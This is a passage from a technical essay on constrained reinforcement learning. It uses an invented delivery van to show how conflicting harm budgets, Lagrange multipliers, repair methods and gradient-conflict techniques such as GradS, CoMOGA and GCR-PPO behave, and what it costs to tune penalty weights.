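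Other guarantees allow a small violation. In one setting of *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the returned policy may exceed each budget by up to a chosen amount ε. This helps absorb estimation error, but it doesn't help if no policy can meet all the budgets even after each is raised by ε.

The van's designer can often check Slater's condition with little effort by running a cautious driving policy and measuring every harm. If all of them are comfortably within budget, the designer can stop looking for a clash. But "cautious" is ambiguous when reducing one harm increases another. Braking early, for example, lowers the risk to pedestrians but raises the risk to the driver behind.

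### What training does when no solution exists

With both budgets at 2.5, each update adds η(P − 2.5) to one multiplier and η(R − 2.5) to the other, where η is the step size. The sum of the multipliers therefore changes by

η(P + R − 5) ≥ η(6 − 5) = η.

Resetting a negative multiplier to zero can only increase the sum, so the sum rises by at least one step size at every update, whatever the van does. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches at least 10,000 after a million updates.

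If the van always learned the exact best policy for the current multipliers, this would do little damage. The van would end up using Slow on every trip, with each harm 0.5 over its budget, while both multipliers kept rising at the same rate. Their ratio would approach 1 to 1, and equal weights prove that these budgets can't be met together. With limits of 4.4 and 2.6 and small steps, the ratio would approach 1 to 5, as in the last row of the search above.

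Impossible constraints do more damage in real training, because a huge multiplier causes huge changes to the network. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring an agent in their small arena never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this constraint with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. An ordinary multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. With the rescaled multipliers described earlier, both the multiplier and the critic's errors stayed bounded.

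Their constraint was impossible to satisfy even on its own, so the run doesn't show two budgets conflicting. They meant the constraint to imitate one that an agent takes a long time to learn to satisfy. Still, the instability came from a multiplier that never stopped rising, and conflicting budgets also make a multiplier rise without stopping.

Rescaling keeps training stable, but it can also hide the warning. Roy and colleagues set each multiplier to

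λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j)),

where training adjusts the z values and a_0 is a constant that sets the weight on the task, λ_0. A plot of λ_k levels off below 1 even if its budget is impossible. The ratio λ_k/λ_0 equals exp(z_k − a_0), which continues to grow as long as z_k does, so this is the number to watch.

A rising multiplier doesn't prove that the budgets conflict, since learning can also stall for a long time when all of them can be met. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can train a separate policy that ignores the task and only minimises the sum of the harms, weighted by the current multipliers. If that policy's total is still clearly above the sum of the budgets under the same weights, more training on the original problem is unlikely to help.

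### Finding the budgets that clash

A designer with a dozen budgets needs to know which of them conflict, and checking them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose the van must keep each harm at or below 3 and also make at least 60 deliveries a day. Slow meets both harm limits. Early-braking and Late-braking both meet the delivery target, but Early-braking meets only the pedestrian limit and Late-braking only the rear-end limit. Any two of the three requirements can therefore be met together, but all three can't, because Slow is the only option that meets both harm limits and it makes 50 deliveries a day.

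The designer wants a set of budgets that cannot all be met together, but could be if any one of them were dropped. Such a set is called an irreducible infeasible subset. A simple way to find one is to remove each budget in turn, test whether the remaining ones can be met together, and put the budget back only if they can. With K budgets this takes K tests.

For example, suppose the requirements are a limit of 2.5 on each harm and at least 60 deliveries. Without the delivery target, the two harm limits still clash, so the target stays out. Removing either harm limit then leaves one that the van can meet, so both go back. Lowering the delivery target would therefore not help. The separating weights shorten this search, because any budget with a weight of zero plays no part in the proof and can be dropped at once.

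The result may depend on the order of removal, and it isn't always the smallest clashing set. There may also be several separate clashes, so the designer should test the whole list again after repairing one.

### Ways to repair the budgets

The table compares five repairs for the van's budgets of 2.5 and 2.5.

| Repair (invented example) | New limits on P and R | Best policy | Deliveries per day |
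|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen both equally, as little as possible | 3 and 3 | Slow on every trip | 50 |
| Keep the pedestrian limit | 2.5 and 5.5 | Early-braking on half of trips, Slow on the rest | 70 |
| Keep the rear-end limit | 5.5 and 2.5 | Late-braking on half of trips, Slow on the rest | 70 |
| Put the same price on loosening each limit | 3.5 and 3.5 | Slow on three trips in four, Early- and Late-braking equally on the rest | 60 |
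| Double the price for the pedestrian limit | 3 and 3.5 | Slow on seven trips in eight, mostly Early-braking on the rest | 55 |

Loosening both limits to 3 requires a total change of only 1 close call per 1,000 km, the smallest of the options, compared with 3 if one limit stays fixed. It also results in the fewest deliveries.

*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) presents a general method for controllers that plan under rules written in a formal logic. The controller always keeps the hard rules and loosens the negotiable ones by the smallest total amount that makes a plan possible. If that total is zero, the original rules did not conflict.

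The paper points out that the same minimum total increase may be divided among the rules in several ways, leading to different behaviour. Suppose the van had no Slow policy and both budgets were 4. Any mix of Early-braking and Late-braking has 10 close calls in total, so the budgets must rise by a total of 2. Budgets of 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4 would all work, each with 90 deliveries. The method doesn't determine whether pedestrians or following drivers should bear the extra danger.

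Ranking the budgets settles that question without any new numbers. If pedestrians come first, the van meets their limit of 2.5 close calls and then gets as close as it can to the rear-end limit, ending up with 5.5 rear-end close calls. But a ranking doesn't limit how many rear-end close calls can be added to meet the pedestrian limit. Compared with having 3 of each, the van has 2.5 more rear-end close calls and 0.5 fewer pedestrian ones, a rate of 5 to 1. The same ranking would have allowed 50 to 1. A designer who ranks budgets should calculate this rate and decide whether it is tolerable.

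Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let training choose the new limits. The idea comes from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which applies it to supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers. The designer sets a price h(u) for loosening the budgets by amounts u_k, and the system solves

maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k + u_k for every k.

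At a solution where h is smooth, the marginal penalty for loosening budget k equals its shadow price λ_k. The method therefore loosens a budget more when meeting it would sacrifice more of the objective. Ding and colleagues need the usual duality results to hold only for the loosened problem, so the method works even if the original budgets cannot all be met.

In the table's fourth row, the penalty for loosening the limits is 5(u_P² + u_R²) deliveries a day. Loosening a limit further adds to this penalty at a rate of 10u_P or 10u_R per unit. Each limit's shadow price is 10 once the van can meet the budgets with room to spare, and the rate equals the shadow price when both limits have risen by 1, to 3.5. Doubling the pedestrian part of the penalty halves the pedestrian loosening to 0.5, which gives the limits of 3 and 3.5.

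This method can also loosen budgets that were already feasible. If the van starts with limits of 4 and 4 and the same penalty for loosening, training raises both to 5, because the first bit of loosening is penalized very little and raising both limits adds 20 deliveries a day in total. That may be fine for a rough target but not for a legal limit. The designer can prevent it by setting the penalty rate above any plausible shadow price, even for the first bit of loosening. That rate is then a penalty weight on harm above the budget, and someone has to choose it like any other penalty weight.

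Sometimes the right fix is to keep the limits and improve the system. A better sensor might let the van brake early only when someone is about to step out, which would add a new corner to the achievable set. Or deployment may have to wait until the van is good enough, as Werling and colleagues advised for their automatic lane change.

Changing the units can also make a clash disappear without making anyone safer. If the van drives 200 km a day, a limit of 2.5 close calls per 1,000 km becomes 0.5 per day. Budgets of 0.5 per day are feasible because the van can stay parked. The best plan is to park it on half of all days and divide the others equally between Early-braking and Late-braking, for an average of 45 deliveries a day. But over the days it drives, it averages 5 close calls of each kind per 1,000 km, twice the original limit.

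### Who should choose the repair

Each repair in the table exposes different people to danger, so whoever had the authority to set the limits should choose among them. If the city set the pedestrian limit and the manufacturer set the other one, the manufacturer may raise its own limit to 5.5, improve the van or keep it off the road. It may not choose 3 and 3 on its own, even though that is the smallest change, because that would also change the city's limit.

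The engineers should report that the budgets conflict, the weights that prove it, and the limits the van could meet instead, in a form that the people exposed to the harm can also judge. If training will loosen the budgets automatically, the same authority should approve the price function beforehand. Otherwise, whoever wrote the training code makes the decision, and the final limits may appear only in a log file.

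### Whether penalty weights avoid the problem

A weighted problem always has an answer, such as Slow when both of the van's weights are 12, but having an answer doesn't make the van acceptable. If 2.5 was the most that anyone should accept, the van is unacceptable whichever method the designer uses, because its streets are the same. Only a designer who sets 2.5 as the budget learns this from the method itself, because the problem then has no solution.

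This reply is convincing when the limits have some basis outside the design process, such as a law or the record of human drivers. It is weaker when the limits were guesses. If the designer picked 2.5 because it sounded strict, finding that it can't be met shows only that the guess was too low, and a weight might have expressed the designer's concern better.

A designer who prefers weights can still get much of the warning by writing down acceptable harm levels and training one extra policy only to minimize the weighted harms. With both weights at 12, the van's lowest weighted harm is 72. Harm levels of 2.5 and 2.5 would give 60, so the designer knows before the van goes on the road that those levels are out of reach. Equal weights would not reveal that levels of 4.4 and 2.6 also can't be met together, so the designer should try several sets of weights.

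## How one budget changes the effect of another

Even when a system can meet all its budgets, each budget affects how much reward the system loses to the others. Suppose the designer of the invented van allows at most 4 pedestrian close calls (P) and 8 rear-end close calls (R) per 1,000 km. The best choice is Early-braking on three trips in four and Fast on the rest, which gives 92.5 deliveries a day. This mix has only 7 rear-end close calls per 1,000 km, so the rear-end budget isn't a constraint, and allowing one more pedestrian close call per 1,000 km would add just 1.25 deliveries a day. If the designer cuts the rear-end budget to 4 and leaves the pedestrian budget unchanged, the same increase would add 10 deliveries a day.

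| Rear-end budget, with P at most 4 (invented) | Best policy | Deliveries per day | Shadow price of pedestrian budget | Shadow price of rear-end budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Early-braking on three trips in four, Fast on the rest | 92.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 6.5 | Mostly Early-braking, with some Late-braking and Fast | 91.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Slow on half of trips, Early- and Late-braking equally on the rest | 70 | 10 | 10 |

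When the rear-end budget is loose, the van can protect pedestrians with little loss of deliveries by braking early, which shifts danger to the drivers behind. At a rear-end budget of 4, early braking is no longer enough, and the van has to use Slow on half its trips. One more unit of pedestrian budget would let it replace Slow with early or late braking on a quarter of all trips, which adds 0.25 × 40 = 10 deliveries a day.

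Tightening one budget can also lower the shadow price of another. With budgets of 9.5 for pedestrians and 4 for following drivers, both bind and each has a shadow price of 2.5. If the designer cuts the budget for following drivers to 3, the van divides its trips equally between Fast and Late-braking. Pedestrian close calls fall to 9, so the pedestrian budget has slack and its shadow price drops to zero. Because the best reward is a concave function of the budgets, tightening a budget never lowers its own shadow price, but it can raise or lower the others.

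A designer who looks at a single price can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who sees a price of 10 might decide that the pedestrian limit is too strict, when loosening the rear-end budget to 8 would cut that price to 1.25. (That doesn't make 8 the right limit, since drivers behind the van would then have 7 close calls instead of 4.)

Dividing the lost deliveries between the budgets is just as hard. Without budgets, the van makes 100 deliveries. A pedestrian budget of 4 alone loses 7.5 of them. A rear-end budget of 4 alone loses none, because Fast already meets it. The two together lose 30. Adding the rear-end budget second loses another 22.5 deliveries, while adding the pedestrian budget second loses all 30, so whichever budget is added second seems to cause most of the loss. It is fairer to report the deliveries under each budget alone and under both, along with the shadow prices.

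With fixed weights, the prices stay the same and the harms change. In the earlier example, raising w_R far enough also increased pedestrian close calls, although w_P was the same as before. The designer can predict the direction of change only for the harm whose weight changed. Let π be the best policy under weights w, and π′ the best under weights w′. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own weights, and adding those two inequalities gives

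Σ_k (w′_k − w_k)(J_k(π′) − J_k(π)) ≤ 0.

If a designer raises only w_R, R can't rise, but P may rise or fall. If the designer then raises w_P to protect pedestrians, that may undo the improvement for the drivers behind. With budgets, the multiplier updates make these corrections during training.

### Constraints that conflict or overlap in training

So far we have assumed that the van finds the best mix. A neural network learns in small steps, and its constraints can interfere with one another along the way. At each step, training estimates a gradient for every cost: the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would raise that cost fastest. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of constraints by the cosine similarity of their gradients,

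cos(g_i, g_j) = g_i · g_j / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_j‖).

The cosine similarity between the gradients of two constraints is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two constraints are conflicting if the similarity is at or below a chosen negative threshold, redundant if it is at or above a chosen positive one, and independent if it is close to zero. The classification can change as the policy changes. In one example, a car has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. At one moment, lane-keeping and avoiding collisions require almost the same change in its driving, while the minimum speed conflicts with lane-keeping.

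A system may be able to meet its budgets even when the gradients of its harms conflict. Suppose the van's only parameters were the shares of trips on which it uses each of its four policies. The cosine similarity between the gradients of its two harms would be about −0.55, but the van could still meet budgets of 4 and 4. If the van could choose only between Early-braking and Late-braking, the similarity would be −1, because any reduction in one harm would increase the other.

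Yao and colleagues note that averaging all the constraint gradients should in principle still lead to the best policy, but they expect two problems in practice. Redundant constraints add up and make the system more cautious than the limits require. Conflicting constraints can keep the system near its starting point, because their gradients push it back whenever it moves away. Nested injury levels, such as "light or worse" and "severe or worse", are probably often redundant constraints, since most changes that reduce one also reduce the other.

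Their method, GradS, changes how each update uses the constraints:

1. Put the constraints in random order and compute the cosine similarity of each pair.
2. Keep the first constraint.
3. Go through the others, keeping each one only if it neither conflicts with nor duplicates a constraint already kept.
4. Draw one of the kept constraints at random. Multiply its gradient by its Lagrange multiplier and by n/N, where n is the number of constraints kept and N is the total number.
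5. Combine the result with the gradient of the reward and update the policy.

Since the order changes every time, two conflicting constraints influence different updates instead of cancelling each other out. The drawback is that dropping constraints from an update adds an error to Yao and colleagues' convergence bound. This error grows with the average number of dropped constraints and doesn't shrink with longer training.

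They tested GradS on simulated robots that earn rewards for following a circular path. One version had two costs, for crossing a boundary and for going too fast, which are likely to be redundant. Another version added a cost for going too slowly, which is likely to conflict with the upper speed limit. The table gives averages over four learning algorithms. The plain method uses all the constraint gradients at once. "Worst cost" is the highest cost as a multiple of its limit, so a figure above 1 means the robot broke a limit.

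| Robot and number of constraints | Plain method: reward | Plain method: worst cost | GradS: reward | GradS: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two | 238 | 1.03 | 250 | 1.10 |
| Ball, three | 164 | 1.68 | 293 | 0.77 |
| Car, two | 148 | 2.05 | 217 | 1.11 |
| Car, three | 22 | 2.94 | 197 | 0.72 |
| Drone, two | 230 | 0.84 | 367 | 0.92 |
| Drone, three | 312 | 1.75 | 551 | 1.01 |

Under the plain method, adding the third constraint cut the car's reward by about 85% and the ball's by 31%. The drone's reward rose by 35%, but its worst cost more than doubled, to well over the limit. These figures are averages across learning algorithms, and the results differed widely between them. For the ball, adding the third constraint reduced the plain method's reward from 229 to about zero with one algorithm and raised it from 177 to 355 with another.

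Two simpler alternatives also had problems. Updating on one randomly chosen constraint earned high rewards, but the average worst cost was between 1.4 and 3.1 times the limit in all six settings. Updating only on the most violated constraint left the car with a reward of about 5 when it had three constraints.

GradS earned more reward on the drone with three constraints than with two. This is odd because an extra constraint can only reduce the set of permitted policies, so it can't raise the best attainable reward. If the other limits were the same in both versions, the policies trained with two constraints must have been far from the best available. A plausible explanation is that the minimum speed helped the drone learn to keep moving.

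GradS also clearly failed in another task, where a simulated car has to reach a goal among obstacles. With GradS, the car's reward fell from 30.6 under two constraints to 2.2 under three, though the plain method earned almost nothing in either case.

In another test, Yao and colleagues gave the ball extra constraints that were close copies of the existing ones. The plain method struggled to learn a safe policy, while GradS performed about equally well however many constraints there were. A designer who splits one harm into many similar types may therefore make training harder, even if the extra limits barely change what behaviour is allowed.

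### Obeying every limit without doing the task

Roy and colleagues found a similar trap in their small arena. They limited how often the agent could leave the ground, stand on lava, look away from a marker, exceed a speed limit or run low on energy. When they trained the agent for 3 million steps with only one of these constraints, it met the limit and learned to reach its goal. The lava constraint made the task much harder, while the limit on leaving the ground made little difference. When they trained it for 10 million steps with all five constraints, it learned to obey them but failed completely at the task.

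One reason is that the rescaled multipliers and the task's weight add up to 1. If a single constraint has ten times the task's weight, the task has 1/11 of the total. With five such constraints, it has 1/51.

Roy and colleagues also suggest that, as constraints accumulate, the policies that obey all of them fall into separate regions. The agent may then have to break some limits to get from a safe but useless policy to a safe and useful one. The van doesn't have this problem when it mixes policies, because any mix of two options that meet the budgets also meets them. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks that meet the budgets may produce one that doesn't.

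Their solution was to add a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. Success then had its own multiplier, which rose while the agent kept failing, and the agent eventually met all the limits and did the task. Training was much faster when Roy and colleagues also applied this multiplier to the ordinary reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer to the goal. They call this a bootstrap constraint, and it gives the ordinary reward a weight of

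max(λ_0, λ_success),

where λ_0 is the weight it would otherwise have. With this change, an agent in their much larger open world learned to reach its goal while obeying four other constraints. It needed up to 50 million steps, and the required success rate was only 80%.

A low reward can therefore result from the budgets themselves or from training that fails to find a better policy. The van's drop from 92.5 to 70 deliveries is due entirely to a stricter budget, so better training wouldn't recover any of it. The arena agent, by contrast, failed even though some policy could obey all five limits and reach the goal. Before loosening a budget because a system achieves so little, a designer can require a minimum level of success and see whether training reaches it. The minimum should be modest, since one that is too high may be impossible to meet alongside the harm budgets. The test should also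 be run in a simulator, because the agent may break the other limits for a while as it learns.

### Thresholds for scores that move together

Developers often train language models on several scores at once, each an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Past a certain level, raising such a score makes the text worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this level a proxy point. They propose using proxy points as thresholds, so that training raises each score to its proxy point and no further.

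They examined whether developers can find these points one score at a time. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score compared the wording of its reply with a reference reply, and the other compared the intent, such as giving information or asking a question. They measured quality as an average of other automatic measures. When they trained the model on either score alone, quality rose and then fell, and the score at which it peaked was the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores. Its peak was at a different pair of values from the two proxy points they had found separately.

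Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the scores. If training on wording also changes intent, the point at which quality starts to fall depends on both. The evidence is limited because the peak comes from a fitted surface, and no individual run reached it. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the best level of one score depends on the other even when the two are uncorrelated. Under either explanation, a developer should choose the thresholds together.

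Correlation between scores also affects which kind of constraint to use. If each score only has to reach a minimum, its multiplier falls to zero once the score gets there, but training on the other scores may keep pushing it up past its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also propose equality constraints, which hold each score at its target.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later concluded that a learned score alone may not be enough to set a threshold. They used the constrained method to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on this score, with a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. The constraint kept the learned score near its threshold, but the true quality continued to change.

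Developers still have to supply such thresholds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for instance, uses a minimum score for each constrained objective.

### Removing conflicts from the update

Some recent methods change the update when gradients conflict. According to *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025), such conflicts are particularly common in reinforcement learning because of its randomness. Some apparent conflicts may therefore be noise, especially for rare harms whose gradients come from only a few events.

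Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn both objectives and budgets into conditions on the next step. Their method, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest change Δ to the policy's parameters that satisfies

g_i · Δ ≥ ω_i e_i for every objective i,

J_k + b_k · Δ ≤ d_k for every harm k.

Here g_i and b_k are the gradients of objective i and cost k, e_i is the most that objective i could gain from a step of the allowed size, and ω_i is the relative importance of objective i. The ω_i sum to 1. The first condition improves each objective in proportion to its importance, and the second keeps each predicted cost within its budget. If the policy already exceeds a budget, CoMOGA leaves out the objectives until the costs are back within their limits. It solves this problem afresh at every update, so it carries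 no multipliers from one update to the next.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on simulated robots with two or four legs. The robots had to follow speed commands and save energy while staying within limits on balance, body height and the timing of their steps. CoMOGA met all three limits on both robots and found a better range of trade-offs between speed and energy than the methods they compared it with. Its advantage was clearest on the two-legged robot, which falls over easily.

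The robots no longer met the limits reliably when ordinary multipliers replaced CoMOGA's handling of the budgets. When the objectives were instead combined into a weighted sum, the robots stayed within the limits but the trade-offs were worse. CoMOGA found the best range of trade-offs on only three of six standard tasks without constraints.

Training took about 17.5 hours on one navigation task, compared with 16.7 to 24.1 hours for three other methods. The computation needed to combine the gradients grows with the square of the number of objectives and budgets, but with three to five of them it took less than a fifth of the training time.

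Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a method that never lets any objective get worse may find only a narrow part of the possible trade-offs. The van's designer should therefore treat the harms as budgets rather than objectives. If reducing pedestrian close calls were an objective, a van that used Early-braking on every trip could never switch to another policy, because all the others have more close calls. With a pedestrian budget of 4, it could add Fast trips until it had used up the budget.

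Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, deal with conflicts inside a weighted sum. A robot's reward can have ten or more terms, some for the task and others that penalise things like excessive force. When two gradients conflict, their method, GCR-PPO, removes the part of the lower-priority gradient g_i that opposes the higher-priority gradient g_j:

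g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j.

Task terms have priority over penalties. If two terms have the same priority, the method treats them symmetrically.

GCR-PPO did better than a plain weighted sum on 10 of 13 standard robot tasks, with an average gain of 4.6%. The gain tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts (a rank correlation of 0.74), but two tasks account for most of the average. A robot that walks while handling objects had about 31 conflicting pairs of terms and gained 34%, and a humanoid with about 3 gained 19%. The other eleven tasks gained about 0.6% on average. Training with GCR-PPO was up to 54% slower.

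Munn and colleagues also created two tasks, running and throwing, with extra requirements such as a long stride or a low hip height. The average gain was 80% for running and 2.6% for throwing, which raised the average over all 15 tasks to 9.5%. As they added objectives, optimising the plain weighted sum tended to improve one term and not the others. Without the order of priority, the gain on running fell to 31%, and throwing did 65% worse than under the plain weighted sum.

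This order of priority would be dangerous if the penalties stood for harm to people. Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the gradient for reducing harm is (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which reduces the harm and leaves the task unchanged. GCR-PPO changes the harm gradient to (0, 1), so the total becomes (1, 1), which improves the task but doesn't reduce the harm. A van trained this way would lose its incentive to protect pedestrians where protecting them delays deliveries. If harm had priority instead, the total would be (−0.5, 1.5), which reduces the harm twice as fast as the original sum but makes the task slightly worse.

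With either order, the update no longer follows the trade-off rates in the designer's weights. As with separate normalisation, this matters less if each harm has a budget.

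## How many numbers must be chosen, and what it costs to find them

A designer who wants to limit K kinds of harm has to choose either K budgets or K penalty weights. The hypothetical delivery van can cause two kinds of harm, so it needs two numbers either way. Stating the weights as trade-off rates still takes K numbers, because the designer needs K − 1 rates between harms and one rate between a harm and deliveries. If budgets take less work than weights, it must be because good values for budgets are easier to find.

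### What makes the list longer

Both lists grow if the right numbers differ between places or groups of people. K harms in M contexts need up to K × M numbers. If the van's designer wants different limits near schools, in shopping streets and on main roads, two harms need six budgets. The designer could instead choose one list and scale it for each context, for example by allowing half as much of every harm near schools. This takes K + M − 1 numbers, or 13 instead of 40 for ten harms in four contexts, but it assumes that all the harms should change in the same proportion.

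The lists also grow if harms interact. Suppose people think a trip with both kinds of close call is worse than two trips with one close call each. A designer using weights then needs an extra penalty for trips with both, and one using budgets needs an extra limit on how often such trips happen. K harms form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 2^K − 1 combinations if single harms and all larger groups are also counted.

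| What gets its own number | 3 harms | 5 harms | 10 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each harm | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Each harm in each of four contexts | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Each harm and each pair of harms | 6 | 15 | 55 |
| Every combination of harms | 7 | 31 | 1,023 |

Decision analysts have long known the problem in the last row. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, set out the standard theory of choosing between options that differ on several attributes. A general way to score such options is a multilinear function,

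u = Σ_Y k_Y Π_{i in Y} u_i,

where u_i scores attribute i from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over every non-empty set Y of attributes. Each set has its own constant k_Y. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, note that analysts usually give up on finding all these constants when there are more than three attributes. Their impression is that analysts often assume a simpler function instead, even when the evidence is against it.

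One simpler function still allows for interactions but needs only one constant per attribute. It is the multiplicative form,

1 + κu = Π_i (1 + κ k_i u_i).

The designer chooses the constants k_i, and κ then follows from the requirement that u equal 1 when every u_i does, so 1 + κ = Π_i (1 + κ k_i). The software in *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* (2013) finds the k_i from the user's answers to questions about lotteries, then calculates κ. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which a person's preferences fit either this form or a plain weighted sum. The number of conditions equals the number of attributes, and each condition involves only two attributes or gambles on one. The paper applies the result to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport, for which the general form would have needed 63 constants.

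For the van, suppose the designer scores the badness of a trip as 0.5 if it has only a pedestrian close call, 0.2 if it has only a rear-end one, and 1 if it has both. Then k_P is 0.5, k_R is 0.2 and κ is 3, since (1 + 1.5)(1 + 0.6) = 4. A trip with both close calls scores κ k_P k_R = 0.3 more than the sum of the two separate scores. With more harms, the same κ applies to every pair, so the function can't treat one pair as worse than the sum of its separate scores and another pair as milder.

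When harms interact, their separate averages no longer determine which policy is better. If one policy causes both kinds of close call on the same 10% of trips, its average badness is 0.1. If another causes each kind on 11% of trips, but never both on the same trip, its average badness is 0.077. The second policy is better even though it has more close calls of each kind, but a designer who limited each kind to 10% of trips would rule it out. Ha and Haddawy state the general result that an option that is better on every attribute is certain to be better overall if the function is a plain sum, or if the attributes vary independently, but not if the function is multiplicative.

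A plain sum is much easier to set up. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), questions about 2K outcomes are enough to find its K scaling constants, because each constant is the difference in utility between two outcomes that differ on a single attribute. Ten harms therefore need questions about 20 outcomes, whereas the general form has more than 1,000 constants. It seems sensible to start with one number per harm and add one for a combination only if people say it matters.

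### Settings that multiplier methods add

A designer who chooses budgets must also choose how training adjusts the multipliers. Roy and colleagues list four settings: the step size, the starting value, the number of steps between updates, and the number of recent steps used to estimate each harm. They used the same four values for every constraint, so ten harms would need ten budgets and four settings.

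These settings still take some work. In preliminary tests, Roy and colleagues found that frequent updates based on many samples made the multipliers overshoot, because many of the samples came from earlier versions of the policy. They used a step size of 0.03 in their small arena and 0.00005, 600 times smaller, in the open world. They updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps in the arena and at every step in the open world. Ubisoft, the games company where they did the work, says in its summary that the multiplier settings stayed the same in the larger world, but the paper lists different settings for the two environments.

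Some methods add more settings to make the multipliers steadier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a standard design from control engineering. Write e for the latest excess J_k − d_k. The multiplier becomes

λ_k = K_I × (sum of past e) + K_P × e + K_D × (recent rise in J_k),

or zero if this is negative. The plain update uses only the first term, so it keeps pushing after the harm has come down. The other two terms react to the current excess and to how fast the harm is changing. The designer now has three numbers to choose instead of one step size, although Stooke and colleagues reported that the results were less sensitive to the settings. They also proposed a way to make training independent of the relative scales of reward and cost, which would remove one reason for retuning.

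*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between this method and the plain update, even after considerable tuning, and on one task neither converged. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes both updates as special cases, and reports less oscillation.

A multiplier method can still require a search over weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps its multiplier and uses the cap as the step size. To find the cap for each environment, the experimenters tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the largest value up to which the reward stayed above 75% of its level without a penalty. They ran this sweep on already trained models, so it took far less computation than training eight times.

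### Trying every combination of weights

The number of training runs needed to find good weights can grow much faster than the number of weights. If a designer tries every combination of r values for each of K weights, the search takes r^K runs. With seven values per weight, this is 343 runs for three harms, 16,807 for five and about 282 million for ten. Even with three values per weight, ten harms take 59,049 runs.

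Roy and colleagues ran searches of this kind in their small arena. They tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Each run lasted 3 million steps, after which they tested the agent on 1,000 episodes. A good policy had to meet the requirements and do well at reaching the goal.

| Requirements | Training runs | Good policies |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker 90% of the time | 7 | Many of the 7 |
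| Also stay off lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 |
| Also avoid running out of energy 99% of the time | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement hardly interfered with the task, and every weight tested was enough to meet it. Lava was often in the agent's way. Only two of the 49 pairs of weights worked, (0.1, 2) and (0.25, 1). In the largest search, more than a billion training steps produced nothing usable.

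This is good evidence that a coarse grid is a bad way to look for weights, but weaker evidence that no suitable weights exist. Neighbouring values in the grid differed by a factor of about two on average, so the search could have missed a small region of good weights. Some of the 343 agents may also have needed more than their 3 million steps of training. The five-constraint runs with multipliers described earlier lasted 10 million steps, and Roy and colleagues didn't test multipliers on these three requirements with the shorter training.

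### Learning from each run

A grid search doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose which weights to try next. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate a better method, bisection, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They wanted the network to keep at most about half of its parameters and used a penalty weight to limit how many it kept. They started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried a value between the highest weight known to be too low and the lowest known to be too high.

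| Run | Penalty weight | Parameters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| High end | 1 | 25.3% |
| Step 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| Step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs, including the two ends. Each run took about eight minutes in the reported timings, so the whole search would take nearly an hour, whereas a multiplier method can solve the problem in one run. The fourth step had already met the limit, and the fifth is, strictly speaking, half a point over it. The extra precision also didn't improve accuracy, which was at least 99.96% on the training data in every run. Trial and error is therefore inconvenient but workable for one weight, and making the answer ten times as precise takes only three or four more steps.

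Bisection works here because the share of parameters falls gradually as the weight rises, whereas the van's harms fall in jumps. Suppose both the van's budgets are 4, and the designer holds w_R at 10 while searching for w_P. Just below 10, the van learns Late-braking, with 8 pedestrian close calls per 1,000 km, and just above 10 it learns Early-braking, with 2. The search closes in on 10 but never finds a policy with about 4 close calls. Meeting both budgets takes the three-policy mix worked out earlier.

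With several harms, a designer can instead adjust all the weights after each run, much as a multiplier method does during a single run. Since every run measures every harm, the number of runs doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of weights. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search strategy can reduce the work. The exponential growth comes from the grid, and would also occur if a designer used a grid to search for budgets.

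### A driving model with one target for every constraint

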